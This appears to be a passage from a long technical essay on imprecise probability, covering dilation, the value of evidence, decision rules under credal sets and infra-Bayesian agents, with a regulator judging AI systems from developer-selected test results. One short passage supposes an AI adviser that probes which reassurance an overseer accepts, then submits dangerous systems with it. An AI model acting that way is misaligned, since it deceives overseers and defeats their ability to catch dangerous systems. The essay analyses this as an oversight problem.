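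The party example lacks the disagreement between distributions that produces dilation. It has a single distribution, which gives Amanda 43% after either statement. In the certificate example, no distribution gives component 1 a probability of 0 whichever certificate the overseer receives, or 1/2 whichever one it is, so the overseer has no shared probability to adopt early. The demand for a real difference behind the mathematics is also easier to meet here than in White's puzzle, because each distribution corresponds to a habit the developer might have, and an overseer could discover that habit.

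Topey also proves that Joyce's defence has an awkward consequence. If Mark's later attitude to heads depends on which side he sees, it must match his attitude to whichever lands face up, the claim or its denial. The toss taught him nothing about the claim, so he must have had different attitudes to the claim and its denial from the start, despite having no evidence about either. A defender can accept this. Any distribution that gives the claim 90% gives its denial 10%, so the two attitudes are mirror images with the same range. This is a problem for anyone who thinks a person with no evidence should treat the two alike in every respect, but it seems a smaller problem than inventing a precise probability.

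The dispute matters for how an overseer words a report. An overseer who reports only "between 0 and 50%" would write the same thing after either certificate. The report could add "and 0 if the developer always certifies component 2 when it can", which is true only after a certificate for component 3. A reader who knows the developer's habit could then find the right figure.

### The accuracy argument

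A separate objection is that someone who wants accurate beliefs should never widen a precise probability. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, begin with a problem for the usual ways of measuring accuracy. On one natural measure, a range is neither more nor less accurate than any probability inside it. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of intelligent life elsewhere could then widen this to a range of 0% to 100%, and later settle on 90% because it is more fun to believe, without either step counting as a loss of accuracy.

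One proposal is to judge beliefs by the guesses they permit. When choosing between two options, a person may not guess one if every probability distribution in their set makes the other more probable. Someone who gives rain a probability of 40% must therefore guess "a fair coin will land heads" over "it will rain". If they widen 40% to a range of 30% to 70%, they may guess either, although rain is still the less likely guess by their original probability. Widening never adds a guess that is more likely to be correct by the original probability, so a person who wants to guess correctly has a reason not to widen.

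This argument concerns widening without new evidence, which is how Builes and colleagues define dilating, and it does not carry over to the certificate. Suppose the overseer must guess between "component 1 is faulty" and an event with a known probability of 40%. Before the certificate, component 1 has a 1/3 probability of being faulty, so the overseer should guess the event. Afterwards, the range is 0 to 1/2, and the overseer may guess either. But if the developer always certifies component 2 when it can, a certificate for component 2 makes component 1 the better guess, at 50%. Without knowing whether the developer does this, the overseer can't dismiss component 1 as the worse guess.

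The argument does apply to an overseer who widens a well-supported figure to seem modest. A regulator with a complete log and a posterior of 2.3% gains no accuracy by reporting 1% to 10% instead.

Builes and colleagues accept that a person may move from a range to any probability inside it without new evidence, since doing so only removes permitted guesses. A regulator with a range of 2.2% to 10.5% could then adopt 2.2%, the figure the developer would prefer. If this choice is wrong, it must be for a reason other than accuracy, such as the consequences of approving a dangerous system.

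### Updating by another rule

Dilation follows from applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, so one might try a different rule. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, Gong and Meng (2021) compare several rules and warn that they can give incompatible conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, they see dilation as a symptom of misspecified inference rather than a special fault of imprecise probability. The inspection example fits this diagnosis well because it specifies the exact probability of each fault but not how the developer breaks ties, and no updating rule can supply that missing information.

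Dempster's rule, a well-known alternative, can hide the gap, however. In this example, it amounts to keeping only the habit that makes the observed certificate most likely. After a certificate for component 3, it keeps the habit of always certifying component 3 when possible, which gives component 1 a probability of exactly 1/2. After a certificate for component 2, it keeps the habit of always certifying component 2 when possible and gives 1/2 again.

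The result is precise, but it rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever happens, and this time reflection does fail. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if component 1 is faulty. An overseer who bet by this rule would sell the ticket for 35 cents before the certificate and buy it back for 48 cents afterwards, losing 13 cents in every case. Gong and Meng list such sure losses among the faults that updating rules can have. Wheeler, in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, replies that a theory built to avoid sure loss avoids every anomaly they describe except dilation. An overseer who wants consistent conclusions from an incomplete model may have to accept dilation.

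### Which selected evidence dilates

In the running example, whether dilation occurs depends on what the regulator can rule out. Suppose each developer runs the test, may rerun it once if it fails, and reports the final result. The probability of danger is then 2.2% to 4.0% after a pass and 59% to 97% after a failure. Both ranges are wider than the regulator's initial single figure of 10%, but neither contains it. This is not dilation in the strict sense, because the evidence has moved the regulator's opinion in a clear direction, with some doubt about how far.

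This stays true for any limit of up to 13 runs. With 14, a dangerous system has a 95.6% chance of passing at least once, slightly more than a safe system's 95% chance of passing a single run. If only the developers of dangerous systems use all their runs, a pass becomes very weak evidence of danger. With no limit, the range is 2.2% to 10.5% after a pass and 0 to 100% after a failure. The strict definition therefore applies, though only narrowly after a pass.

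A single range that contains the prior isn't enough for dilation either. In the earlier example with two tests, a pass on test 1 and silence about test 2 gave a range of 0.5% to 27%, which contains the prior of 10%. But a failure on test 1 with the same silence gives 27% to 97%, which excludes it, so the experiment as a whole doesn't dilate the probability of danger.

Dilation is clearest when a source's aims are unknown. Suppose an AI adviser knows whether a system is dangerous and announces "safe" or "dangerous", but the overseer cannot tell whether it always reports truthfully or always says the opposite. Either announcement widens the probability of danger from 10% to a range of 0 to 100%, just as Walley's second toss widened the range for the first. If the overseer knows that the adviser is right at least half the time about both dangerous and safe systems, taken separately, the probability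 of danger is at most 10% after "safe" and at least 10% after "dangerous", so strict dilation no longer occurs.

An unknown selection rule can also leave a range unchanged. Pedersen and Wheeler describe a thick coin, black on one side and white on the other, that lands on its edge 40% of the time and on each side 30% of the time. When it lands on its edge, the person announcing the result says "black" or "white" for unknown reasons. The probability of hearing "black" on the second toss is 30% to 70%, both before and after hearing the first result. A regulator could be in the same position if a developer labels ambiguous test transcripts as it pleases. The regulator's range for the next label already allows for every way of labelling that transcript, so the previous label doesn't widen it.

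More evidence of the same kind won't necessarily reverse dilation. *Divisive conditioning* (1997), a follow-up to Seidenfeld and Wasserman's study, shows that in some statistical models dilation persists no matter how much data arrives. Evidence about the source is more useful. In the inspection example, past records showing that the developer certifies component 2 in 40–60% of ties would narrow the range from 0–50% to 29–38%. The narrower range still counts as dilation, but it would seldom change a decision.

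## Whether to use or ignore evidence an adversary may have chosen

An overseer may do better to ignore a message that will widen its range of probability whatever the message contains. An overseer that has a single probability for every claim does not have this problem, because evidence that takes no resources to get or use cannot lower the expected value of its decisions.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof that looking at free evidence before deciding never has lower expected utility than deciding immediately, and has higher expected utility if the evidence might change the decision for the better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

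In the running example, suppose approving a safe system gains 1 point, approving a dangerous one loses 19, and rejecting a system scores 0. These values give the regulator its threshold of 5%. Without a test, approving 1,000 systems would gain 900 points and lose 1,900, so the regulator rejects them all and scores 0. With an honestly reported test, it approves the systems that pass, gaining 855 points from the safe ones and losing 380 from the 20 dangerous ones, for a total of 475. A useless test would have left the score at 0, because the regulator could still reject everything.

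The short proof, as Bradley and Steele (2016) describe it in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, compares an average of maximums with a maximum of averages. Someone who looks at the evidence first can choose the best action for each possible result, while someone who doesn't look must choose one action for all results, which can't do better than the best action for each.

Evidence is "free" here if learning it does not change the value of any outcome. Learning who committed the murder is not free for someone about to read the detective novel, because it makes the novel less enjoyable. The theorem also assumes that people expect to update by Bayes' rule and then maximise expected utility.

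### How updating can do worse than ignoring

The theorem can fail for credal sets. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) gives an example that is easy to adapt to oversight. Suppose two-thirds of systems of a certain kind are safe, and an overseer has to predict whether a particular one is. The overseer receives either message A or message B, but knows nothing about how the messages relate to safety.

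An overseer who ignores the message and always predicts "safe" is wrong 1/3 of the time. No way of using the message can guarantee a lower error rate, because the message may be pure noise.

Suppose instead that the overseer updates on the message. Message A might go only to safe systems or only to dangerous ones, so receiving it widens the probability of safety from exactly 2/3 to a range of 0 to 1. Whichever prediction the overseer makes could then be certain to be wrong. An overseer who guards against the worst case will therefore toss a coin, which is wrong half the time whatever A means. The same happens after B. Across 300 systems, ignoring the messages leads to 100 errors and updating on them leads to about 150. The overseer can foresee this and would even pay not to receive the message.

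This is time inconsistency, in which the best plan before the message differs from the action that looks best afterwards. Averaging over the possible meanings of the message does not reliably solve the problem. According to *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014), also by Grünwald and Halpern, many "noninformative" priors, including the uniform one, can lead to worse decisions than ignoring the information.

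Ignoring the message is the best worst-case policy whenever, for every probability of safety in the set, the message might be unrelated to safety. In the running example, a pass might be unrelated to safety if developers can retry the test without limit, because every system would show a pass if they all did so. The regulator should then reject every system, as it would without the test. Updating also leads to rejection here, because the range after a pass reaches 10.5%, well above the threshold.

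If developers can retry at most once, a pass must carry some information about whether the system is safe. Approving every system that passes then gains at least 171 points per 1,000 systems, which a regulator that ignored the test would forgo. Similarly, in the example with messages A and B, suppose the message came from an adviser known to be right more than two-thirds of the time, both when the system is safe and when it is dangerous. Following the adviser would then lead to fewer errors than always predicting "safe".

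### When the adversary makes its choice

Grünwald and Halpern explain time inconsistency with two games against an adversary they call a bookie. In both games, the bookie picks a distribution from the credal set and wants the overseer to make mistakes.

If the bookie has to pick a distribution before the message arrives, the overseer should ignore the message. Two-thirds of systems are safe under every distribution in the set, so always predicting "safe" is wrong only one-third of the time.

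If the bookie picks the distribution after seeing the message, the overseer should update on the message. Whether the message is A or B, the bookie can pick a distribution in which that message always means danger. Always predicting "safe" could then be wrong every time, and tossing a coin gives the best protection.

A developer's disclosure policy, such as "publish passes and withhold failures", fits the game in which the bookie picks first. Even a hostile developer who knows how the overseer makes decisions cannot make a safe system dangerous by changing the message attached to it. If 200 of 300 systems are safe, always predicting "safe" leads to 100 errors, whatever messages the developer sends.

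An AI adviser that tailors its answer to each overseer is still describing the same 300 systems, so tailoring alone does not make this the other game. The overseer's position changes if the adviser can also influence which systems come up for a decision. Suppose it tries out several reassurances, sees which one the overseer accepts, and then submits only dangerous systems with that reassurance attached. The two-thirds figure no longer applies to the systems the overseer sees. *When Ignorance is Bliss* allows for an adversary of this kind, who can decide after seeing the observation whether to let the other player take part.

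Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that most decision-makers do not face a bookie. Decision-makers may just not know which distribution is correct. The games are still useful because they prompt the overseer to ask what the other side can change after the message arrives.

### Rectangularity

Updating and planning ahead agree when the credal set is rectangular. Each distribution in the set assigns a probability to each message and, given each message, a probability to each hypothesis. The set is rectangular if it contains every distribution that combines the message probabilities from one member with the hypothesis probabilities from any member, chosen separately for each message.

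The set in the example is not rectangular. It contains a distribution in which A always means danger and another in which B always does. It cannot contain one in which both do, because every system would then be dangerous, and two-thirds are known to be safe.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set is rectangular, updating on the message and then guarding against the worst case always gives a plan that was also best before the message arrived. An overseer could make any set rectangular by adding the missing combinations. But in the example this would add every possible distribution, including one in which all systems are dangerous, so the overseer would lose the one useful fact it had.

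Without rectangularity, the best plan may be neither to update nor to ignore the message. In the earlier inspection example, the developer certifies one of the two components that the overseer has not picked. Suppose that moving the inspection to the remaining component takes a little extra effort. An overseer who ignores the certificate sees no reason to move, and finds the fault in 100 of 300 systems. An overseer who updates considers two extremes: the fault may be equally likely to be in either uncertified component, so that moving wastes effort, or it may be certain to be in the remaining one. This overseer's best hedge is to move about half the time, which finds about 150 faults. An overseer who planned ahead would have chosen always to move, which finds 200.

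### One cautious probability

*Robust Probability Updating*, by Thijs van Ommen and colleagues, describes a method that gives the overseer a single probability without requiring it to know the selection rule. It models the problem as a game in which whoever chooses the message tries to make prediction as hard as possible without lying. The recipient looks for the probabilities with the smallest expected penalty in the worst case.

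In the earlier die example, a recipient who hears "it is between 1 and 4" should give 1 and 2 a probability of 1/3 each, and 3 and 4 a probability of 1/6 each. The recipient hedges this way because, after a 3 or a 4, the speaker might always say this or might never say it. In the inspection example, the same method gives component 1 a probability of 1/3 after either certificate.

The answer sometimes depends on how the recipient will be scored. Suppose the fault is in one of four components, with probability 1/3 each for components 1 and 2 and 1/6 each for components 3 and 4. The developer says either "it is in 1 or 2" or "it is in 2, 3 or 4". Component 2 gets 33% after either message under the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it gets about 38% after the shorter list and 28% after the longer one. Van Ommen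 and colleagues prove that the choice of score makes no difference for some kinds of message, for instance when every message leaves exactly two possibilities, provided the score treats all possibilities alike.

A cautious probability is a good hedge, but readers could mistake it for an estimate. In the inspection example, an overseer who reports 1/3 should mention that the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, depending on the developer's habit.

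### A partial rescue of Good's theorem

Bradley and Steele keep the range and change the decision rule instead. In their example, ten black and ten white marbles are split between two urns, ten to each, in an unknown arrangement. A fair coin decides which urn a marble will be drawn from, and a bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The bet is worth 1 on average. But learning which urn the coin chose widens the probability of black from 1/2 to a range of 0 to 1. Someone who guards against the worst case would then refuse the bet and get 0, so they would pay anything less than 1 to avoid learning which urn it was.

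A more permissive rule forbids an action only if another action is better under every distribution in the set. Under this rule, a person who learns which urn it is may either bet or decline. Bradley and Steele picture the set as a committee. One member is sure that all the black marbles are in urn X. She thinks learning is worth 1.5 if the committee will bet on X and decline on Y, and −0.5 if it will do the opposite. She doesn't know what the committee will do, so she can neither rule out learning nor insist on it.

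This result holds generally because, by Good's theorem, each member considers learning at least as good as not learning if the committee then acts as that member would. The permissive rule always leaves those actions open, so it never forbids learning. It may also allow people to pay to avoid evidence, and Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for credal sets does better.

Pedersen and Wheeler describe a rule that never allows people to refuse relevant free evidence. It keeps the actions that are best under at least one distribution, then chooses between them using the least informative distribution. In the urn example, someone following the rule would presumably treat black as 50% likely after learning the urn, and take the bet. The final choice depends on one distribution, so an overseer who uses a set because no single distribution seems justified may not want this rule. Pedersen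 and Wheeler themselves doubt that rationality always requires people to accept free evidence.

The permissive rule does not require an overseer to avoid evidence, but it offers little protection against using evidence badly. It allows an overseer who receives message A to predict either "safe" or "dangerous", and the overseer might be wrong every time.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a theory for AI agents in a world too complex for them to model exactly. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a set of hypotheses and chooses the policy with the best worst case across them. Bayes' rule discards the possibilities that an observation rules out, but the infra-Bayesian updating rule keeps a record of how much value the agent's plan would have earned in them under each hypothesis.

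Suppose the overseer plans to predict "safe" after message B, and message A arrives. The table shows the number of correct predictions over all 300 systems. In each sum, the first number is for systems with message A and the second is for systems with message B.

| Prediction after A | If A goes to the 100 dangerous systems | If A goes to the 200 safe systems | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
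| "Safe" | 0 + 200 = 200 | 200 + 0 = 200 | 200 |
| "Dangerous" | 100 + 200 = 300 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 50 + 200 = 250 | 100 + 0 = 100 | 100 |

Ordinary updating drops the second number in each sum, so it leads to a coin toss. With both numbers included, predicting "safe" has the best worst case, and the overseer keeps to its original plan. If A is bad news, B must have been good news, and the plan would have done well under B.

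*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agents of this kind for simple repeated choices. In the main learning experiment, an agent chose repeatedly between two options, one paying a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying option also had a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The researchers measured regret, which is how far an agent's expected reward fell short of that of the best policy for someone who knew which world they were in.

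| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that a badly wrong prior caused, but it did no better than a Bayesian with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to about a hundred times as much regret. A regulator that always prepared for dishonest developers would suffer a similar kind of loss whenever most of them were honest.

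In another experiment, a predictor read the agent's policy in advance and set the rewards based on it, somewhat as a developer might anticipate an overseer. The agent consistently found the best policy when it knew the rewards and the predictor's accuracy.

These were very small problems with a few possible outcomes. Aryal and colleagues compared their agents only with ordinary Bayesian agents, not with agents that keep a set and update it in the usual way. The experiments therefore support guarding against the worst case when a prior may be badly wrong, but they do not show how much the special updating rule adds.

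### Committing to a response in advance

An overseer can get the same consistency by deciding beforehand how to respond to each possible message and keeping to that plan. Ye argues in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that more free evidence is always at least as good as less for anyone who is certain to follow the plan that was best in advance. More evidence makes more plans available, and ignoring the evidence is still one of them. The overseer who would pay to avoid message A has no reason to pay if it can trust itself to predict "safe" even after receiving A.

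A regulator could publish such a policy before developers submit anything. It might promise to treat a pass with a complete log as honest and a pass without a log as no evidence. It would have to keep that promise even when an undocumented pass looked impressive. The policy should also cover withdrawn submissions, since a developer that can choose which systems reach a decision can make the regulator's prior wrong. It should still let the regulator use evidence it can check itself, such as a failure it can reproduce, because ignoring a message is justified only when the regulator does not know how the message relates to safety.

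The policy can cover the overseer's reports as well as its actions. Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and Grünwald and Halpern extend this idea to sets. An overseer that updates on the message it receives reports a probability of danger between 0 and 100% for both A and B, although exactly one-third of the systems that receive this report are dangerous. An overseer that treats A and B as the same message reports one-third and is calibrated. Grünwald and Halpern prove that for any convex set, some grouping of the messages makes the reports calibrated and as narrow as calibration allows. An overseer should choose the grouping before it reads the messages, so that it can't pick the one that gives the answer it wants.

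## Choosing an action when the probability is a range

A regulator that has settled on a range still has to act. Take the regulator that has seen one pass and doesn't know which developers retry the test, so that its probability of danger runs from 2.2% to 10.5%. Deploying the system gains 1 if it is safe and loses 20 if it is dangerous, and delaying gives 0. If the probability of danger is p, then:

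expected value of deploying = (1 − p) − 20p = 1 − 21p

Deploying breaks even when p is 1/21, or about 4.8%, which lies inside the range. Deploying is worth +0.54 at the low end of the range and −1.20 at the high end. A regulator with a single probability would only have to check whether it was above or below 4.8%, but a regulator with this range also needs a decision rule.

### Six decision rules

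| Rule | Which actions it allows | Result here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin expected utility | The action whose lowest expected value is highest | Delay |
| Hurwicz mixture | The action with the highest weighted average of its lowest and highest expected values | Delay if the weight on the lowest value is above 31% |
| Minimax regret | The action that could fall least far short of the best available one | Delay |
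| E-admissibility | Any action that is best under at least one distribution | Either |
| Maximality | Any action, unless one alternative is better under every distribution | Either |
| Interval dominance | Any action, unless an alternative's lowest expected value is above its highest | Either |

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed the theory of maximin expected utility in 1989. In this example, a maximin regulator compares −1.20 for deploying with 0 for delaying. Only the upper end of the range matters, so a one-sided bound of "at most 10.5%" would be as useful to the regulator as the full range. Delaying has an advantage here because its value is certain. If delaying left an older system with unknown risks in use, it would have a bad worst case too.

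The Hurwicz mixture gives a weight α to the lowest expected value and 1 − α to the highest, so deploying scores −1.20α + 0.54(1 − α). This score is positive when α is below 0.31. Setting α to 1 gives maximin. The weight reflects the decision-maker's attitude to uncertainty, so a developer and a regulator who agree on the range can still disagree about deploying.

Under minimax regret, the regulator chooses the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best action is smallest. Deploying falls 1.20 short of delaying if the probability of danger is 10.5%, and delaying falls 0.54 short of deploying if it is 2.2%, so the regulator delays. But the developer can change this decision by proposing an option that nobody would choose. Suppose it adds an unrestricted release that gains 5 if the system is safe and loses 150 if it is dangerous. At 2.2%, delaying would fall 1.63 short of this release.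 Ordinary deployment could still fall at most 1.20 short, and the unrestricted release could fall 11 short, so the regulator now chooses ordinary deployment.

E-admissibility is Levi's rule, and maximality is Walley's name for the permissive rule under which Good's theorem still partly holds. The two rules always agree when there are only two actions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, orders the rules by strictness. Every E-admissible action passes maximality, and every action that passes maximality also passes interval dominance.

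With a third action, E-admissibility and maximality can differ on which actions are allowed. Suppose a limited release gains 0.3 if the system is safe and loses 8.1 if it is dangerous. It is better than delaying when the probability of danger is 2.2%, and better than full deployment when it is 10.5%, so maximality allows it. But full deployment is better than the limited release whenever the probability is below 4.8%, and delaying is better than the limited release whenever it is above. The limited release is therefore never the best action, and E-admissibility rules it out. A committee might well agree on such a compromise even though none of its members thought it the best action.

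When a rule allows both deploying and delaying, the regulator needs another way to choose. Levi adds tests that depend on the decision-maker's values, and under these a regulator that cares most about the worst case would delay. The law can also set a default, which is delay if the developer has to show that deployment is better, and deployment if the regulator has to justify blocking a system.

### Paying for another test

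Suppose the regulator can also order an independent retest that reveals whether the system is dangerous, and then deploy only if it is safe. If the retest lowers the value of the outcome by 0.1, this plan is worth 0.9 − p, which is 0.88 at the low end of the range and 0.80 at the high end. It is the best action under every distribution, and its lowest value is above the highest value of deploying at once, so all six rules choose it. The plan would be best for any probability of danger between 0.5% and 90%, so the regulator doesn't need a precise estimate.

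Real tests are less reliable. The regulator could instead run the original test once itself, which reduces the plan's value by 0.1, then deploy after a pass and delay after a failure. That plan is worth between 0.33 and 0.74 after the reduction. It is still best under every distribution, and five of the rules select it. Interval dominance also allows deploying at once, because deploying could be worth 0.54, which is more than the plan's minimum of 0.33. This is a weakness of the rule, because it compares the plan's value at a probability of 10.5% with deployment's value at 2.2%, and the probability can't be both.

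After a pass on the regulator's own run, the probability of danger is 0.5% to 2.4%. After a failure, it is 26% to 65%. Neither range includes 4.8%, so in each case every rule gives the same answer.

### Ellsberg's case for caution

If no further test is available, a regulator that delays because of the worst case needs to justify that caution. Supporters of maximin usually appeal to Ellsberg's bets. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, describes a version with two urns of black and white balls. Half the balls in the first urn are black, and nobody knows the proportion in the second. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether they win on black or on white.

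A single probability cannot justify preferring the known urn for bets on both black and white. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on black must think black is less than 50% likely in the unknown urn. White is then more than 50% likely there, so they should prefer the unknown urn when betting on white. Maximin allows both preferences if, for example, the credal set gives black in the unknown urn a probability of 30% to 70%. The lowest chance of winning a bet on either colour is then 30% in the unknown urn and 50% in the known one. E-admissibility and maximality also allow these choices, but they allow the opposite ones too.

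Maximin also fits the bets on the urn with thirty red balls and sixty that are black or yellow. It ranks red above black, because red wins a third of the time and black might never win. It ranks "black or yellow" above "red or yellow", because "black or yellow" wins two-thirds of the time and "red or yellow" might win only a third of the time. But the second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize for yellow added to both, so adding the same prize has reversed the preference. Expected-value maximisers never reverse a preference in this way. As Hill explains, maximin gives up this consistency to rank every pair of actions, while maximality keeps it and leaves some pairs unranked.

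Sources disagree about how common this caution is. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) describe aversion to unknown odds as ubiquitous in the real world, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments that found Ellsberg's pattern less often than most people assume. Hill adds that people tend to prefer the unknown urn when the urns contain ten colours instead of two, which is hard to explain with maximin.

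Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that Ellsberg's choices are a mistake, because people bring their everyday suspicion of rigged odds into laboratories where nobody has rigged the odds. They also argue that anyone who accepts these choices as rational must accept behaviour that most economists would find absurd, such as avoiding information or letting irrelevant past costs affect a decision.

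Single probabilities can represent this suspicion. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the person offering the bet will hear which colour they choose and then fill the unknown urn with the other colour. Their chance of winning with the unknown urn is 40% on either colour, so they should prefer the known urn both times. These preferences don't contradict each other, because the contents of the unknown urn depend on the bet.

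Likewise, in the running example, if the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that developers of dangerous systems retry until they pass, its probability of danger is 6.6%. Deploying is then worth −0.38, so the regulator delays without needing a set of probabilities or a special rule. It would deploy only if it put the chance of retrying below 28%. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's answer therefore works well for a regulator that can estimate this chance, but not for one that would have to make it up.

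### Elga's two bets

The best-known argument against ranges concerns decisions made one after another. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines someone who will be offered two bets on a claim H, such as "It will rain tomorrow".

| | If H is true | If H is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet A | −10 | +15 |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 |
| Both bets | +5 | +5 |

An overseer could face the same payoffs if a system has a flaw in either its code or its training data. Each kind of flaw has its own safeguard, which costs 10, and the right safeguard prevents a loss of 25. Buying both costs 20 and is certain to prevent the loss, for a net gain of 5.

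The person in Elga's example cares only about money, knows that both offers are coming, and learns nothing about H between them. They give H a probability of 10% to 80%, so bet A is worth between −5 and +12.5, and bet B between −7.5 and +10. A permissive rule lets them refuse each bet, so they may end up with nothing when accepting both would have guaranteed 5. Someone with a single probability will never refuse both, because bet A is worth taking if that probability is below 60% and bet B if it is above 40%, so at least one is always worth taking. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have single probabilities.

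Elga considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. A person could bet as if their probability were the midpoint of the range, here 45%, but they would then have to value a ticket that pays 100 dollars if H is true at exactly 45 dollars. If the evidence can justify such an exact price, he sees no reason why it can't justify an exact probability. Alternatively, refusing bet A could narrow the person's range to 60% to 80%, which would lead them to accept bet B. But this would be as strange as becoming more confident of rain because they had chosen to wear a poncho.

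Refusing bet A might instead commit the person to accepting bet B. Elga objects that bet B pays the same whether or not anyone offered bet A earlier. A person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently, and breaking a plan costs them no money.

Chandler and Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend maximin against the argument. Judged separately, both bets have a negative worst case, so a short-sighted maximin chooser would refuse them. But a chooser who looks ahead can work out what will happen:

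- After accepting bet A, accepting bet B guarantees 5, while refusing it leaves a worst case of −5. The chooser will accept.
- After refusing bet A, accepting bet B has a worst case of −7.5, while refusing it gives 0. The chooser will refuse.

Accepting bet A therefore leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0, so maximin requires accepting both bets. Chandler proves that this works for any range, provided the chooser is sure that they will choose rationally later, remember the first choice and keep the same opinion of H. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that maximin escapes his argument, but pointed out that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

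Chandler shows that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance can allow refusing both bets even for someone who looks ahead. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, respond that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people can choose rationally with ranges without them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think a rule may legitimately permit refusing both bets without requiring it. They also argue that Elga's reasoning, if it worked, would also show that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a pair of bets.

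An overseer can often avoid the problem by deciding on both safeguards together. Buying both is then worth 5 under every distribution, so even the permissive rules require buying at least one. The problem remains when separate agencies decide, or when the decisions come years apart. A regulator can then record why it refused the first safeguard and treat the second as part of the same decision. Elga's objection to keeping plans is weaker here than against his imaginary bettor, because developers and the public rely on a regulator's policy, which gives the regulator a reason to keep to it.

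### Higher stakes and wider ranges

Dividing every gain and loss by a thousand doesn't change the answer that any of the six rules gives. For example, a maximin chooser who knows nothing about an urn would be as cautious with a one-dollar bet on it as with a billion-dollar one. That seems wrong to Brian Hill, who thinks people may reasonably act on a hunch when little is at stake but should want firmer beliefs when the stakes are high.

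In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill replaces the single credal set with a series of sets, each inside the next. Larger sets rule out fewer probabilities, so the regulator can be more confident in whatever all their members agree on. Hill compares this to a scientific community, where a view shared by the leading scientists deserves some confidence, and more if every scientist shares it. He then uses a function called a cautiousness coefficient to assign each decision a set, which is larger when the stakes are higher. The decision-maker can then apply maximin, maximality or another rule to that set.

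In the running example, the sets could depend on how many retries the regulator allows for:

| Assumption about retries | Probability of danger | Lowest expected value of deploying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.3% | +0.52 |
| At most one | 2.2% to 4.0% | +0.15 |
| At most two | 2.2% to 5.4% | −0.13 |
| Any number | 2.2% to 10.5% | −1.20 |

Suppose the regulator is fairly confident that developers retry at most once, but not confident enough to risk many lives on it. For a trial with a hundred users, it could use the range of 2.2% to 4.0% and deploy. For a national release, it would take into account that developers might retry any number of times and, using maximin, delay.

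This approach also separates facts from values better than a single set does. In his survey, Hill considers someone who uses a range of 40% to 60% for an urn whose contents are unknown. They might have other information about the urn, or they might not mind uncertainty much, and the range alone doesn't show which. With a series of sets, an evaluator could report the four ranges in the table, and elected officials could decide how much confidence a national release requires.

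The theory leaves the officials to choose that level, and they also have to decide what counts as one decision. A developer could divide a national release into a thousand small ones, each with stakes low enough for the narrow range. The regulator would then approve all of them, even though it would have refused the national release. To prevent this, the regulator would have to add up the stakes of all the releases that depend on the same evidence.

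### Machines that learn their own ranges

AI systems can use these rules too. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, trained systems to produce a credal set for each new case and then choose by a version of maximin. The set is wide when the training data contain few similar cases. The rule also ignores differences among smaller losses, for example by using only the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

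In a simulated driving task, an agent could take a long safe route or a shortcut through three hazardous places. The shortcut was better on average, but about 27% of drives along it ended in a crash. The agents planned from a fixed set of records, which sometimes included very few visits to the hazardous places. Löhr and colleagues compared three agents:

| Agent | Behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Maximises average reward using a single estimate of the crash risk | Always took the shortcut |
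| Avoids large losses using a single estimate | Took the shortcut when the records were sparse |
| Avoids large losses using a credal set | Never crashed, however sparse the records |

The middle agent was trying to avoid disasters, but it failed because it estimated the risk as zero until the records included a crash. A credal set does better because a few safe visits are weak evidence of safety. If one visit in five ended in a crash, five visits in a row would still be safe about a third of the time.

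Löhr and colleagues also tested their method on medical images that they corrupted more and more severely. At every level of corruption, its worst losses were no higher than those of the other risk-averse methods. Its average loss was slightly higher on clean images and lower on badly corrupted ones.

The driving task suits a cautious rule because a safe route is always available and has few drawbacks. The width of the credal sets also depends only on the amount of relevant data, so if someone had deleted the crashes from a large set of records, the sets would be narrow and wrong, as HIP-LLM's ranges would be.

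### When the range changes the action

If the whole range lies on one side of the break-even point, its width doesn't affect the choice between deploying and delaying. A regulator that knows developers can retry at most once has a range of 2.2% to 4.0%, and it would deploy under all six rules. Narrowing the range further would waste money if deploying and delaying were its only options.

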